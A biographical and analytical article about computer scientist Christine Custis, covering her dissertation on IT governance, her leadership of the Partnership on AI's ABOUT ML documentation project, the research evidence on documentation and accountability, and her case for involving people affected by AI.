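# Christine Custis: career and public views, from MITRE to the Partnership on AI and the Institute for Advanced Study

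## Education, industry work and research on how firms govern technology

Christine Custis is an American computer scientist and information-systems scholar who has worked in industry, business schools and nonprofit research on how organizations develop and govern technology. Her best-documented work is at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit coalition of companies, civil society groups and academic bodies that develops guidance on responsible AI. She later moved to the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton, New Jersey. Alondra Nelson leads the institute's Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab, which studies genomics, artificial intelligence, space exploration and public health, according to the institute.

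Custis began working around 2000, in technical and consulting jobs, and completed a doctorate at Morgan State University in 2014. She then held a faculty post at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and by May 2019 she was an assistant professor at Shenandoah University in Virginia. Between then and 2024 she worked at the Partnership on AI, where she led its documentation project, ABOUT ML, and was later promoted to Director of Programs and Research. In 2024 she held a fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study (Civic Science Fellows, *Christine Custis*), and a 2025 speaker listing gives her title there as Lab Manager (Falling Walls, *Christine Custis*).

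### Degrees and industry work

Custis's page on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, lists a bachelor's degree in computer information systems from Florida A&M University, a master's in computer science from Howard University and a doctorate in business administration from Morgan State.

The author's note to Custis (2019), a business-advice article in *An Entrepreneur's Most Bankable Skill*, has the fullest list of her industry employers: IBM, the consulting firm BearingPoint and the MITRE Corporation, "among others". It also gives her "over 18 years" of experience, and the estimate that her career began in about 2000 is based on that figure. Later biographies mention only IBM and MITRE, in varying order, so the sequence of the three jobs is uncertain.

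MITRE is a not-for-profit company that runs research and development centers for the US government. According to MITRE (2026), its work ranges from defense and cybersecurity to transportation and health, so knowing that Custis worked there gives little idea of what she did. Her biographies from PAI, the OECD, Civic Science Fellows and Falling Walls give no dates, job title or projects for her time at MITRE. Several mention "a plethora of technical publications and awards" but give no titles, and no MITRE publication under her name has been found.

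They do describe Custis's career as a whole as one in strategy, project management and enterprise architecture. Enterprise architects describe an organization as one connected system, from its business processes down to its data, software and hardware, and use the description to plan changes. An architect might trace which departments take part in paying suppliers and which programs hold the records, and discover that two departments maintain separate software for the same job. The architect would then design a target system and a sequence of projects for reaching it. *The Architecture of Enterprise Architecture* (Blevins, 2006), a MITRE paper, examines where this work fits among an organization's other processes and what it needs to succeed in complex settings. MITRE staff evidently worked on the subject, but that is not evidence that Custis did so there rather than at IBM or BearingPoint.

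*Towards a sociologically-oriented approach to Enterprise Architecture using the theory of structuration* criticizes the most popular enterprise architecture frameworks, including those of the US federal government and the Department of Defense, for taking a purely technical view. They concentrate on business goals, strategies and governance, but a new architecture also changes people's roles and duties and the workplace culture, often with unexpected consequences.

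Custis made a related complaint about her own assignments in *Centering the Humanity in Technology* (2025), an interview-based profile from Civic Science Fellows. She recalled that the assignments were always about affecting people but were sometimes "very vacant of those people's insights and inputs". She was looking back over about two decades, and the remark follows a passage that covers IBM, MITRE and PAI together, so it is weak evidence about any one employer. It is better evidence of how she now sees her technical career, which is that she wanted to see how systems affected the people they were for, and delivering those systems did not always give her the chance.

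### The 2014 dissertation

Custis's doctoral work concerned the gap between a firm's technology and its business plans. Her path to the doctorate began in November 2007 at a conference of the PhD Project, which the KPMG Foundation founded in 1994 to recruit minority professionals from business into doctoral programs. The conference is for people who are considering leaving their careers for a doctorate, so she was probably still working outside academia at the time. It is unclear whether her MITRE job came before the conference or overlapped with her studies. After she defended her dissertation, the PhD Project announced it in the newspaper AFRO and described her as one of only 46 African American women who were professors of information systems in US business schools.

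*What Are The Factors Affecting A Firm's Ability To Innovate?* (Custis, 2014) examines whether the way a firm governs its technology and organizes itself affects how innovative it can be.

IT governance is the set of policies and procedures an organization uses to choose, run and oversee its information technology. They determine, for example, who may approve a purchase and who is responsible for a failed project. One firm may leave these decisions to each division, while another sends every large purchase to a central committee. The committee may prevent waste and duplication but also delay a good idea by months, so the effect of governance on innovation is hard to predict.

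IT-business strategy alignment is the fit between a firm's goals and what its technology plans equip it to do. A retailer that competes on low prices is well aligned if it spends its IT budget on cutting logistics costs, and poorly aligned if it spends the money on a luxury shopping app. Researchers had studied alignment for years before Custis did. The 1997 study *Business Strategic Orientation, Information Systems Strategic Orientation, and Strategic Alignment* measured it through a mail survey of North American financial services and manufacturing firms. The study related alignment to business performance and to how effective people judged the firm's information systems to be.

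Custis was interested in another outcome, innovative orientation, which she defined as the level of innovation a firm can achieve. By this definition, a firm could rate highly before bringing any new product to market.

Custis drew her hypotheses from contingency theory and open systems theory. Contingency theory holds that there is no single best way to run an organization, because the right arrangement depends on circumstances such as size, technology and market. Open systems theory holds that an organization depends on exchange with its surroundings and has to adjust as they change. Both suggest that fit matters more than any particular rule or reporting line. Custis therefore argued that a firm's governance policies and structure can influence how well IT and business strategy match, and can also affect innovative orientation. The abstract adds that a gain in innovative orientation might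 improve the firm's performance, but the reported results do not cover this.

To test the hypotheses, Custis sent an 18-question electronic survey to a group of IT managers, coordinators, vice presidents and C-level executives. The answers supported a positive relationship between organizational structure and both alignment and innovative orientation. They also linked alignment to innovative orientation, with a positive relationship where the strategies matched more closely and a negative one where they matched less closely. These last two results are nearly the same finding, since any positive relationship links high values to high values and low values to low ones.

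The abstract gives no separate result for IT governance, though it is the first factor introduced. The survey may have found no clear link, or Custis may have treated governance as part of another variable. The abstract therefore doesn't support citing the dissertation as evidence that better IT governance makes firms more innovative.

The result for structure is also hard to interpret, because the abstract refers to a "properly structured organization" without naming the feature of structure that was scored against innovation. It could be how far down the hierarchy people may take decisions, for example, or how closely departments work together, so a manager could not tell from the abstract whether to centralize or decentralize. The abstract also omits the number of respondents and the size of the coefficients, which would indicate how precise and how strong the relationships were.

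Even a very large sample would leave a further problem, which is that a survey of this kind shows association and cannot by itself establish cause. Influence might run the other way. A firm that has already innovated successfully has good reason to bring its IT staff into strategic planning, and alignment would then follow from innovation. Or some third factor might produce both. Let A stand for a firm's alignment score, I for its innovation score and Q for the general quality of its management, and suppose that

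A = aQ + u

I = bQ + v

where a and b are positive numbers and u and v are random influences unrelated to Q and to each other. The covariance of A and I, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is then ab times the variance of Q. That is a positive number whenever firms differ in the quality of their management. A survey would find aligned firms to be more innovative, although in this model alignment does nothing for innovation.

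In the same algebra, Q can also stand for a person's overall opinion of their employer if that person rates both the firm's alignment and its innovativeness. An executive who is proud of the company will tend to rate both high, and a disgruntled one will tend to rate both low. Researchers can reduce this distortion by taking the two measurements from different people, or by replacing one set of ratings with outside records such as product launches. To test for causation, they would have to follow firms over time and compare those that changed their governance with similar firms that did not.

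Another method is the case study, which lets a researcher follow a decision through an organization and see where it speeds up or stalls. Arikan and Borgman (2020), in *IT Governance*, used seven cases within one large Dutch multinational bank to examine how governance fosters or hinders radical innovations that depend on IT, though one bank may be a poor guide to firms in general. Researchers were still asking whether governance helps or hinders such innovations six years after Custis's dissertation, which is one more reason not to read a governance result into her findings.

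Custis's respondents were managers and executives, which suits a study of how firms work. The study did not include customers or members of the public who are affected by a firm's systems but never use them. Her definition of innovative orientation also did not consider whether an innovation was good for these groups.

### Business schools before and alongside PAI

Custis taught at two business schools before moving into AI policy at PAI, although the 2025 Civic Science Fellows profile goes directly from IBM and MITRE to her post as director there. After her doctorate she joined the Saunders College of Business at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and by May 2019 she was at Shenandoah's Harry F. Byrd, Jr. School of Business. The date of her move is not on record. At Shenandoah she continued her dissertation's theme in both teaching and research, focusing on how enterprises should use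 information systems and technology to innovate and meet their goals.

Custis wrote her 2019 article for business owners during this period. In it, she advised founders to treat a product's launch as a first version and keep revising it as they learn. She recommended holding focus groups, running surveys and testing variants of a web page against each other. She also advised them to study behavioral data, which she considered often at least as important as what customers say directly. She urged readers to "capture every detail about engagement and interaction", including users' age, gender, location and device, and recommended sentiment analysis, the attempt to infer from data how customers feel about a product.

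Custis pays attention to people here in a way she did not in the dissertation, but from a seller's point of view. Users supply information and the founder decides what to do with it. The article does not discuss privacy or consent, and the only people it considers are current and prospective customers. In the 2025 profile, Custis described data about location and preferences in a much darker tone, as something people give away to systems that then steer their behavior. This contrast is weak evidence that she changed her mind, because the article is a short piece of marketing advice and the two occasions called for different things. It is still a useful indication of how she was writing in public shortly before she went to PAI.

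Custis kept her post at Shenandoah University after joining the Partnership on AI (PAI). An early PAI staff biography, *Christine Custis*, lists her as both Head of ABOUT ML and Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability and an associate professor at Shenandoah, a step up from her 2019 rank. The biography dates from Rebecca Finlay's time as PAI's acting executive director. Finlay was chief executive by the time PAI published *Welcoming New Team Members and Roles at PAI*, which announced that Custis would take on AI safety as well. The OECD page includes safety in her title and still lists her at Shenandoah, so the two jobs evidently overlapped beyond her first months at PAI. For at least that long, she taught future managers how firms should use technology while leading an effort to change how the makers of machine learning systems document them.

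## Leading ABOUT ML: documentation as a route to accountability

By the late 2010s, most organizations that published principles for artificial intelligence promised transparency. Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, cite a collection of 50 such statements, 47 of which mention it. The people responsible for keeping that promise also had product deadlines. *Bridging AI Principles to Practice with ABOUT ML*, a Partnership on AI (PAI) blog post from around the end of 2019, describes engineers and product managers who work toward quarterly goals and often get no reward for ethical diligence. They had to choose between spending time on good practice, which risked missing a deadline, and shipping on time without applying the principles. PAI warned that this tension can burn out the people who champion responsible AI.

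PAI proposed documentation as the remedy, meaning both the written records of how a team designed, trained, tested and maintained a machine learning (ML) system and the process of making them. Much of the argument depends on timing. If a form requires a team to check, before collecting any data, whether users have consented to be in the dataset, the team can still get their consent, but a team that checks only after training may have to remove records and train the model again.

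Researchers had already designed several templates. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people and the ethical risks its makers considered. Raji and Yang found that such templates ranged from one page to more than ten, with no agreement on which practices worked best.

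### What Custis inherited

The idea for ABOUT ML came from people other than Custis. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story* traces it to meetings in about 2018 and 2019 among Hanna Wallach, Meg Mitchell, Jenn Wortman Vaughan and Timnit Gebru, whose work included datasheets and model cards. Wallach and Mitchell suggested that PAI take on the work. Francesca Rossi and Kush Varshney of IBM approached PAI with a similar idea, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped argue for combining the efforts. Jingying Yang was the first program lead, and Deborah Raji and Alice Xiang edited the first draft of the guidance.

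Partnership on AI (2019) announced the project on April 25, 2019. It planned to publish successive drafts, as internet standards bodies do, and then have member organizations try the recommendations. It would call something a best practice only once there was a large body of evidence that it worked. The first draft appeared that July.

By December, according to Raji and Yang, the project had a Steering Committee of 30 people from PAI's partner organizations. It had also engaged the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab to run Diverse Voices panels, which gather feedback from people a technology policy affects but its drafters might not otherwise consult. Raji and Yang pointed out that there was no record of what people affected by ML systems wanted the documentation to report. The project was therefore concerned with these people from the start, and Custis later made that concern central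 to her own public arguments.

The date Custis joined PAI is unknown. Her early staff biography, *Christine Custis*, is undated, and the same page lists Sarah Villeneuve as ABOUT ML's program lead. The earliest dated evidence of Custis at PAI is a blog post under her name from April 14, 2021, so she joined between May 2019 and April 2021. By then, ABOUT ML had a first draft, a committee and a completed round of panels.

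### Custis's plan for 2021

In *Operationalizing AI Ethics Through Documentation*, Custis (2021) compared documentation with the technical standards behind air travel, household appliances and secure websites. People rarely think about these standards, she wrote, because "they just know it works". She wanted the ML industry to have similar guidelines. She argued that organizations should write them together, because separate efforts would duplicate work and were unlikely to meet the needs of everyone who builds, uses or is affected by ML systems.

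The comparison is only partly convincing. Passengers trust aircraft in part because regulators can ground one that fails an inspection, and PAI had no such power over a team that left a form blank. Custis may have had this limit in mind, since she also wanted to prepare organizations for "standards, regulation, and even certification".

According to Custis, the project had already worked out what transparency meant to different groups, and its task for 2021 was to find out "how people, processes, and tools must adjust". Her dissertation was also about how organizations work.

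She set out four main pieces of work. PAI would release version 1 of its Reference Document within months. Two new research fellows would begin studies. Jiyoo Chang would examine what stops organizations from documenting their systems, and Surya Karunagaran would examine which visual layouts suit which readers. Later in the year, PAI would begin to publish a Playbook of templates and guides. Organizations would then test these materials in pilots, and PAI would revise them in response. Custis also expected to draw on other PAI research, for example by using reports of AI incidents to identify risks that the documentation questions should cover.

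PAI carried out most of this plan, though some of it ran late. Raji and Yang had expected version 1 at the beginning of 2020. Partnership on AI's *About This Document and Version Numbering*, which is part of version 1, dates the release to mid-2021 and says the Steering Committee met to review the text on April 13, the day before Custis's post. Chang presented findings at a webinar that November, according to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML, The Value of ML Documentation Webinar* (2021), and published a paper with Custis the following year. No published results from Karunagaran's study have been found. The Playbook was still "forthcoming" when version 1 came out. By 2022 PAI was referring readers to an ABOUT ML Resources Library, which seems to have replaced it. The first pilot was complete by that autumn.

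### How the Reference Document works

Version 1 is a collective work that combines earlier research with public comments and feedback from the panels. PAI issued it as an organization. Custis headed the program at the time, but it is unclear how much of the text she wrote.

Partnership on AI's *Project Overview*, the opening section, uses "transparency" for any act of communication or disclosure about a system. It uses "accountability" more narrowly, for "the answerability of actors for outcomes", which includes tracing what a system did and identifying who takes responsibility. A company could therefore disclose a lot about a system without anyone being answerable for its outcomes.

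PAI set three subgoals. The first is accountability inside the organization. To produce records for its own reviewers, a company must build tools, give staff time and win the support of executives. The second is to then adapt those records for outsiders such as customers, policymakers and affected non-users. The third is to spread the practice across the industry.

This order is practical, but it means that at first the same organization writes the record, reads it and decides whether it is good enough. Even at the second stage, PAI expected the contents to depend partly on what organizations were willing to share.

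Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* treats documentation as both an artifact, like a nutrition label, and the process people follow to produce it. That process begins before anyone writes code and continues for as long as the system is in use. Suppose, for example, that a housing association wants a model that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency.

At the design stage, the team records the system's purpose, which uses it considers sensitive and what oversight they need. It might write that the model decides the order of visits, that nobody may use it to decide who pays for damage, and that a person must read every report of a gas leak. For the data, the team records where the dataset came from and its limits. If the dataset is five years of telephone requests, tenants who avoid the phone because they speak little English will hardly appear in it.

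The team documents what it trained the model to predict and why. Perhaps it chose repair cost as a stand-in for urgency. Having to write down the reason might expose the mistake, because a broken smoke alarm is urgent but cheap to replace.

PAI advises teams to choose their tests before they choose a type of model, so that the model does not influence how they judge it. Suppose the team corrects its target and tests the new model on 100 urgent requests, 80 from fluent English speakers and 20 from other tenants. The model flags 76 of the first group and 10 of the second. A record that gave only the overall success rate of 86 percent would be accurate, but it would hide the difference between 95 percent for fluent speakers and 50 percent for everyone else.

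After release, the record should list who monitors the system and which events call for an update, such as a new online form that changes who reports faults. PAI did not specify how large a model change must be before the team has to revise its documents, and it warned against a process too daunting to keep up.

If a smoke alarm request later waits six weeks, a manager can use these records to find out who chose the target and who approved it. But the manager still has to ask, and someone has to be obliged to answer. PAI cautioned that transparency is not enough to ensure good outcomes and can do harm. For instance, a hospital that published the images used to train a diagnostic system would violate its patients' privacy.

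### The first pilot

PAI first tested its guidance with an Irish startup whose product collects drug safety information from medical journal articles. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (Chang, 2023) identifies the startup as Biologit. According to Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice*, the team had written extensive documents before its first product launch, using ABOUT ML's resources and other guides. The team had followed these guides meticulously but still had many questions about what it was documenting, why and for whom.

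PAI held remote workshops with the team every two weeks. Participants also kept a weekly online diary and completed a survey three times during the pilot. There were probably only a few participants. PAI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), which describes a later pilot at the United Nations, contains a passage about a startup with six remote team members and an upcoming product launch. The passage fits Biologit but not the UN, so PAI probably carried it over from the earlier summary.

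The pilot identified three needs: a shared understanding of why the company documents its work, a clearer idea of who reads the documents, and better coordination between staff. Bruno Ohana, Biologit's chief technology officer, later told an ABOUT ML meeting that its documents were becoming "more targeted and more relevant". Keeping them up to date was harder. *Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024) quotes a participant who said that most documents were produced ad hoc or "often long after a release".

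Tanjaya thanks Custis, Chang, Tina Park and Kasia Chmielinski for designing and carrying out the initial pilots, without specifying what Custis herself did.

The pilot usefully describes one willing team's difficulties, but it had no comparison group, and its evidence is largely participants' reports on their own work. PAI did not set out to measure whether the product became safer or whether anyone outside the company could hold it to account. Tanjaya also notes that participants in all three pilots focused on internal teams and product users, so the pilots provide little evidence of how documentation affects people who never use the system.

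### Does documentation produce accountability?

The UN pilot came closer to testing this. The UN's humanitarian affairs office runs a voluntary review in which outside experts assess the technical quality and ethics of aid organizations' predictive models. The organizations fill in a model card first. During PAI's workshops, the office's team recognized that an organization might leave out unflattering information. Reviewers often could not tell whether their advice had any effect, and the organizations did not have to act on it. So a process can have model cards and independent reviewers and still be unable to make anyone correct a model. The evidence is slight, since only three people answered PAI's first survey and four the second, but the team knew its own process well.

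To examine why documentation often falls short, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. Twelve worked at AI platform companies, eight at large technology corporations and four at consulting firms. A startup founder called documentation a luxury. One interviewee asked of knowledge already in a developer's head, "why do I have to take the time to write it?" Some engineers preferred other work because documentation did not count toward their performance evaluations or promotion.

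Only nine of the 24 used public templates such as model cards, and they adapted them to their own needs. Several found it especially hard to predict how others might misuse a model, which is among the most important things for an outsider to know. Because Chang and Custis recruited people whose jobs already involved documentation, the study can't show how common the problems are across the industry, and it probably understates how many teams write nothing.

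Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found similar problems. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, they identified documentation as one of the main sources of difficulty between teams. Their study drew on 45 practitioners from 28 organizations, according to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023).

Bhat and colleagues scored 132 documents against the original model card proposal, including 30 that did not claim to be model cards and served as a comparison. Most teams that had adopted the term failed to provide meaningful and comprehensive information. Their documents were weakest at explaining how they had collected their data, what their test results meant and what they had done about ethical risks. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, displayed each model's description under the heading "Model Card" without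 checking its contents. The study covered only public documents. Companies may keep better ones internally, but outsiders have to rely on the public ones.

Some evidence also supports documentation. Chang and Custis cite a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, which found that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies and identified four ways documentation could improve governance: informing people who later use a system, helping teams work together, prompting ethical deliberation and supporting good development practice. But only eight of the 37 frameworks came with any evidence about their use, and Winecoff and Bogen found that poor incentives, scarce resources and awkward workflows often prevented the benefits.

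A defender of ABOUT ML could reply that these failures support its emphasis on process. A blank section in a model card may reflect a manager who allowed no time for it. Chang and Custis's interviewees described several ways to address this, such as refusing to launch a product until its documents had passed review, or making documentation a task in the project plan. Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML that prompts data scientists to fill in a model card while they develop a model. In a lab study with 16 participants, those who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns, but a lab study can't show whether they would do so for months under real deadlines.

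The reply is partly persuasive. Better incentives and tools should produce fuller documents, and writing them may improve some decisions. But none of this gives outsiders the power to demand an answer, and neither the pilots nor the studies by Chang and Custis and by Bhat and colleagues measured whether documented systems did less harm. The evidence supports the more modest claim that good records make it easier to hold someone accountable if a person with authority reads them and acts.

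Outside pressure is one source of that authority. Partnership on AI (PAI)'s *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation*, another part of the Reference Document, acknowledges that it is especially hard to win support and resources when no audit or procurement rule requires documentation. In September 2024, PAI's *Transparency Through Documentation* still described industry practice as inconsistent, incomplete and unstandardized. By March 2026 the law was changing. PAI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) called 2026 the year in which transparency obligations become enforceable. Under the EU AI Act provisions that PAI expected to take effect later that year, companies that provide AI systems must give the organizations deploying them enough documentation for those organizations to meet their own legal duties. Such a requirement addresses the missing incentive that Chang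 and Custis's interviewees described, though it is not evidence that ABOUT ML influenced the law. A company can also meet a legal duty with a poor document, so the effect will depend heavily on how closely regulators and deployers read what they receive.

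## Directing research and advising on policy: the case for including people affected by AI

Custis's job at PAI grew in two steps after she took charge of ABOUT ML. PAI first added AI safety to her work on fairness, transparency and accountability. It announced that she would integrate three areas of its programming: ABOUT ML, the wider fairness, transparency and accountability program, and Safety-Critical AI. Madhulika Srikumar led the safety program, which dealt with the responsible publication of AI research and planned to develop safety norms for AI products. The announcement mentions no safety research by Custis herself.

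PAI then promoted her to Director of Programs and Research, most likely in 2022. The undated announcement also introduces Stephanie Ifayemi as PAI's new head of policy, and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, says Ifayemi founded PAI's policy department that year. Custis's speaker biography for the 2023 South by Southwest festival, *Christine Custis*, already lists her new title.

As director, Custis managed planning, operations and priorities for the whole program and research team at the Partnership on AI (PAI). According to *Christine Custis*, her Civic Science Fellow biography, she led work on safety, AI's effects on labor and the economy, and public understanding of AI, as well as PAI's efforts to make systems more transparent and include more people in research and design. PAI also wanted her to find international collaborations, particularly among the communities most affected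 by AI.

Custis shared the intellectual direction of this work with Jason Millar, who held a research chair in the ethical engineering of robotics and AI at the University of Ottawa. PAI appointed him part-time Distinguished Research Director, responsible for its overall research directions. PAI's publications from these years are therefore poor evidence of her own views. For example, PAI credits Stephanie Bell with jointly leading the creation of its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, part of the labor work, and does not mention Custis. The paper on documentation that Custis wrote with Jiyoo Chang is the clearest PAI research in her name.

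Custis had probably left the director's post by early 2024. Bell had already served as acting director of programs and research when PAI announced Bell's next job, and that announcement referred to PAI's mission "in 2024".

### Advisory work

Custis also advised public bodies. Her OECD page lists her as a civil society member of ONE AI, the organization's network of AI experts. Her biography as a fellow describes this as membership of an expert group on trustworthy AI. Neither page links her to a particular meeting or report.

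According to the fellow biography, she also "advised and collaborated with" the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National AI Research Resource Task Force, which drew up plans for a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. The same list includes the Global Democracy Coalition, New America's Open Technology Institute and a cybersecurity center at the University of California, Berkeley. "Advised and collaborated with" could mean anything from months of drafting to a single conversation, so the list is better evidence of the range of her contacts than of her influence on any policy.

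### The fellowship and the Working Group

Custis already knew Alondra Nelson's work when she saw a LinkedIn post about Nelson's return to the Institute for Advanced Study from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The post also advertised a fellowship in Nelson's lab. Custis applied and soon became the institute's first Civic Science Fellow, with funding from the Rita Allen and Kavli foundations. Both foundations also support the lab, along with the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations and several others, according to the institute's *ST&SV Lab*.

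Her assignment was to support the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which Nelson leads. The Institute for Advanced Study's page *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* lists 37 members, including Custis, Ifayemi and Deborah Raji, who had co-edited the first draft of ABOUT ML. Some members are known for work on discrimination by current systems and others for work on catastrophic risks. All take part in a personal capacity, so employees of AI companies can endorse a recommendation without clearing it with their employers, but it also means that no company has promised to follow one.

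According to Civic Science Fellows, each formal meeting combines private sessions with public workshops. At a session in Hawaii in March 2024, Custis heard educators describe how they used AI or what they feared about it, and artists ask how it would affect their work. On March 14 the group held a panel with the Shangri La Museum of Islamic Art, Culture & Design on how openly developers should share AI models. The Institute for Advanced Study named as speakers a university provost, a schoolteacher, a researcher from the AI company Anthropic and two technology policy specialists. None was an artist, so the artists Custis remembered probably spoke from the audience or at another session.

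Custis helped plan the group's meetings and synthesize their results. This work could carry real influence, because the people who synthesize the results choose which remarks reach those who write recommendations. But no published example shows a workshop comment making its way into a recommendation, and it is impossible to tell how often comments did so.

The group had made two submissions before her fellowship began, one on AI accountability to a US agency in June 2023 and one on global governance to the United Nations that September. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page lists a third, from March 2024, on "open" models, which other people can download and run. Custis's part in it is unknown. She told Civic Science Fellows that the group had begun by responding to government proposals and that she wanted it to "set strategy instead of just reacting".

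Her best-documented contact with NIST also dates from the fellowship. On September 13, 2024, she and Nelson moderated a session at which academics and civil society groups advised the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up the previous November. The safety institute was preparing for the first meeting of an international network of such bodies. The participants came from 15 organizations, including ones in Senegal and South Africa, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it, so the published summary can't be used as a record of Custis's opinions.

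Custis stayed at the lab. A 2025 speaker listing gives her title as Lab Manager, while the Institute for Advanced Study's 2025–26 booklet lists her as Research Associate and Program Manager, her latest position on record.

### Why include people who never use a system?

Custis made her case for participation in two interviews. The Kavli Foundation, a funder, published the first, McKissick's *Ethics Lessons from AI*, and Civic Science Fellows posted a notice of it under the same title on September 17, 2024. Civic Science Fellows, the fellowship program, published the second as a profile in 2025. Neither interviewer pressed her on objections, and the argument below is reconstructed from short remarks.

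The case for including people affected by AI begins with those Custis calls "impacted non-users", who do not use a system but feel its effects. Suppose a hospital buys software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-books those patients' slots. The booking clerks are the users. The patients never see the software, but when two of them arrive for the same slot, one has to wait.

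Custis also holds that people in this position know things that developers do not. The hospital's records show who missed an appointment but seldom why. A patient might explain that the first bus from one district arrives after the clinic opens. The hospital could then give people from that district later appointments, which would help them more than double-booking would.

Custis concludes that the work is incomplete without the people affected by AI. "It's not done until everyone participates," she told Civic Science Fellows, referring to products, policies and science alike. She asked for two-way collaboration, which goes further than collecting people's opinions.

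Custis says that including affected people "isn't just ethical, it makes the science better". The ethical reason is that people deserve a say in what affects them. In the hospital example, this would apply even if the patients told the developers nothing new, because they are the ones who wait. The scientific reason needs a different kind of support, because it is a prediction that a project will do better with affected people's knowledge, and that could be false in a particular case.

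The two reasons can also lead to different decisions. A developer could learn about the bus from a timetable and improve the software without giving patients any say. Patients might also object to the use of their home address, and removing it might make the predictions less accurate. A developer who cared only about accuracy would then overrule them, while one who accepted the ethical reason would have to take the objection seriously, even if the software performed worse.

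Custis supports the scientific claim with her experience. She does not cite studies comparing projects with and without participation, for example by how many serious faults each kind found before release. The NIST session offers a reason to expect a benefit, at least in safety testing. Participants argued that testing a model in isolation cannot reveal its risks to users and affected non-users, and that evaluators should also study the settings in which people deploy it. One participant said that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and their surroundings, and so is not a property of the model. Participants also wanted ethnographers to help test language models in underrepresented languages, where a tester without local knowledge may miss a false interpretation. Outside knowledge could plausibly improve tests in these ways, but some of it would come from social scientists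 rather than affected people.

While at PAI, Custis wanted to include patient advocates in the breakout rooms during external discussions about AI in healthcare, and was baffled to get "so much pushback". She concluded that specialists can easily come to see the people a product is for as "being in the way".

Only her side of this dispute is public, and she did not name the organizations or describe their reasons. They may have thought that patients had nothing to add to a technical discussion, which would directly challenge her scientific claim. Or they may have worried about confidentiality, or about whether a few advocates could speak for patients in general. A closed technical session might protect confidentiality, but patients would then need another chance to change the decision before it is made.

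### Who takes part, who pays and who decides

A project that literally had to include everyone before it was finished would never be finished. A widely used model may affect millions of people, so somebody has to choose a few of them, and those few may not be typical. Professional advocates have the time and confidence to attend meetings, but the worst-affected patients may not. Random selection reduces the organizer's influence over who attends, but it can miss small groups. If 3 percent of a hospital's patients depend on one unreliable bus, a random panel of 12 has about a 69 percent chance of including none of them (0.97^12), and a panel of 100 still has about a 5 percent chance.

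The best reply is to select people according to what is at stake for them. The hospital could recruit patients who depend on that bus and publish a list of the groups it failed to reach. The developers would then be more likely to hear about a serious problem than if they had consulted nobody, even though the panel would not represent all patients. That is enough for the scientific claim. The ethical claim is harder to satisfy, because absent patients still have no say.

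Participation also takes money and time. Product teams that leave documentation until after a release are unlikely to welcome months of meetings, and a delay can also hurt patients if the product would have helped them. Participation burdens the participants too. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), point out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of unrecognized work, such as labeling the data from which models learn. An unpaid advisory panel could add to that work. Participants in the NIST session suggested that governments might offer civil society groups incentives to report harms from AI. Paying participants would meet part of this objection, and a developer could limit the expense by holding the fullest consultations on the systems that could do the most damage.

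The most serious objection is that people may be consulted without gaining any power over the decision. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks forms of public involvement by how much control citizens gain, and classes consultation as tokenism because officials remain free to ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues warn of a similar problem in AI called "participation-washing," in which a company could use the fact that it consulted people to make a product look legitimate.

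Custis's slogan leaves unclear how much power she wants affected people to have. "Not done" could mean that they must agree before a release, which would let any group block a product that benefits others. It could also mean only that they must attend, in which case a company could listen and change nothing. Her call for collaboration in both directions suggests something in between, but she does not explain in either interview who would decide when developers and affected people disagree.

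One workable compromise is to agree beforehand which decisions participants can change, and to require developers to publish their reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Similarly, some participants in the NIST session wanted outside organizations to see how developers had used test results in the next version of a model. They also suggested that governments examine how AI affects the distribution of power and is affected by it, rather than only asking civil society to describe AI harms.

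The Working Group is closer to consultation than to shared control. Teachers and artists can speak at its public events, but its recommendations come from its members, most of them specialists. The lab has since planned a more permanent channel for public views. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Civic Science Fellow* advertisement, for a post in 2026, describes a digital platform where people could discuss research policy and comment on proposals. The advertisement does not mention Custis. The platform would need the same kind of obligation to respond to comments.

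### Agency and personal data

Custis's concern about power extends to people who do use technology. She defines human agency as people's ability to keep their autonomy in a world that technology increasingly shapes. She told Civic Science Fellows that "we're not the users anymore; we're the product", because companies profit from data about people's locations, preferences and choices. She compared the result to a parasite taking control of a small crustacean and steering it toward the light.

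Custis describes the architecture of many applications as "coercive", yet she also says that people hand over their data willingly. Both can be true if people agree to each small exchange without agreeing to the combined effect. Someone may share a location to get directions and a list of favorite songs to get recommendations, without choosing to let a company predict when they are most likely to buy something. This doesn't show that every recommendation is coercive, since a person who asks for help choosing a film may get exactly what they wanted. Custis named no particular applications and cited no evidence on how strongly they alter behavior, so her remarks are more useful as a warning than as a measure of that effect.

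The data problem also limits what participation can achieve. A panel of users might persuade a company to write a clearer consent form, but is much less likely to persuade it to give up its main source of income. Rules on what data companies may collect would probably do more than more workshops would.

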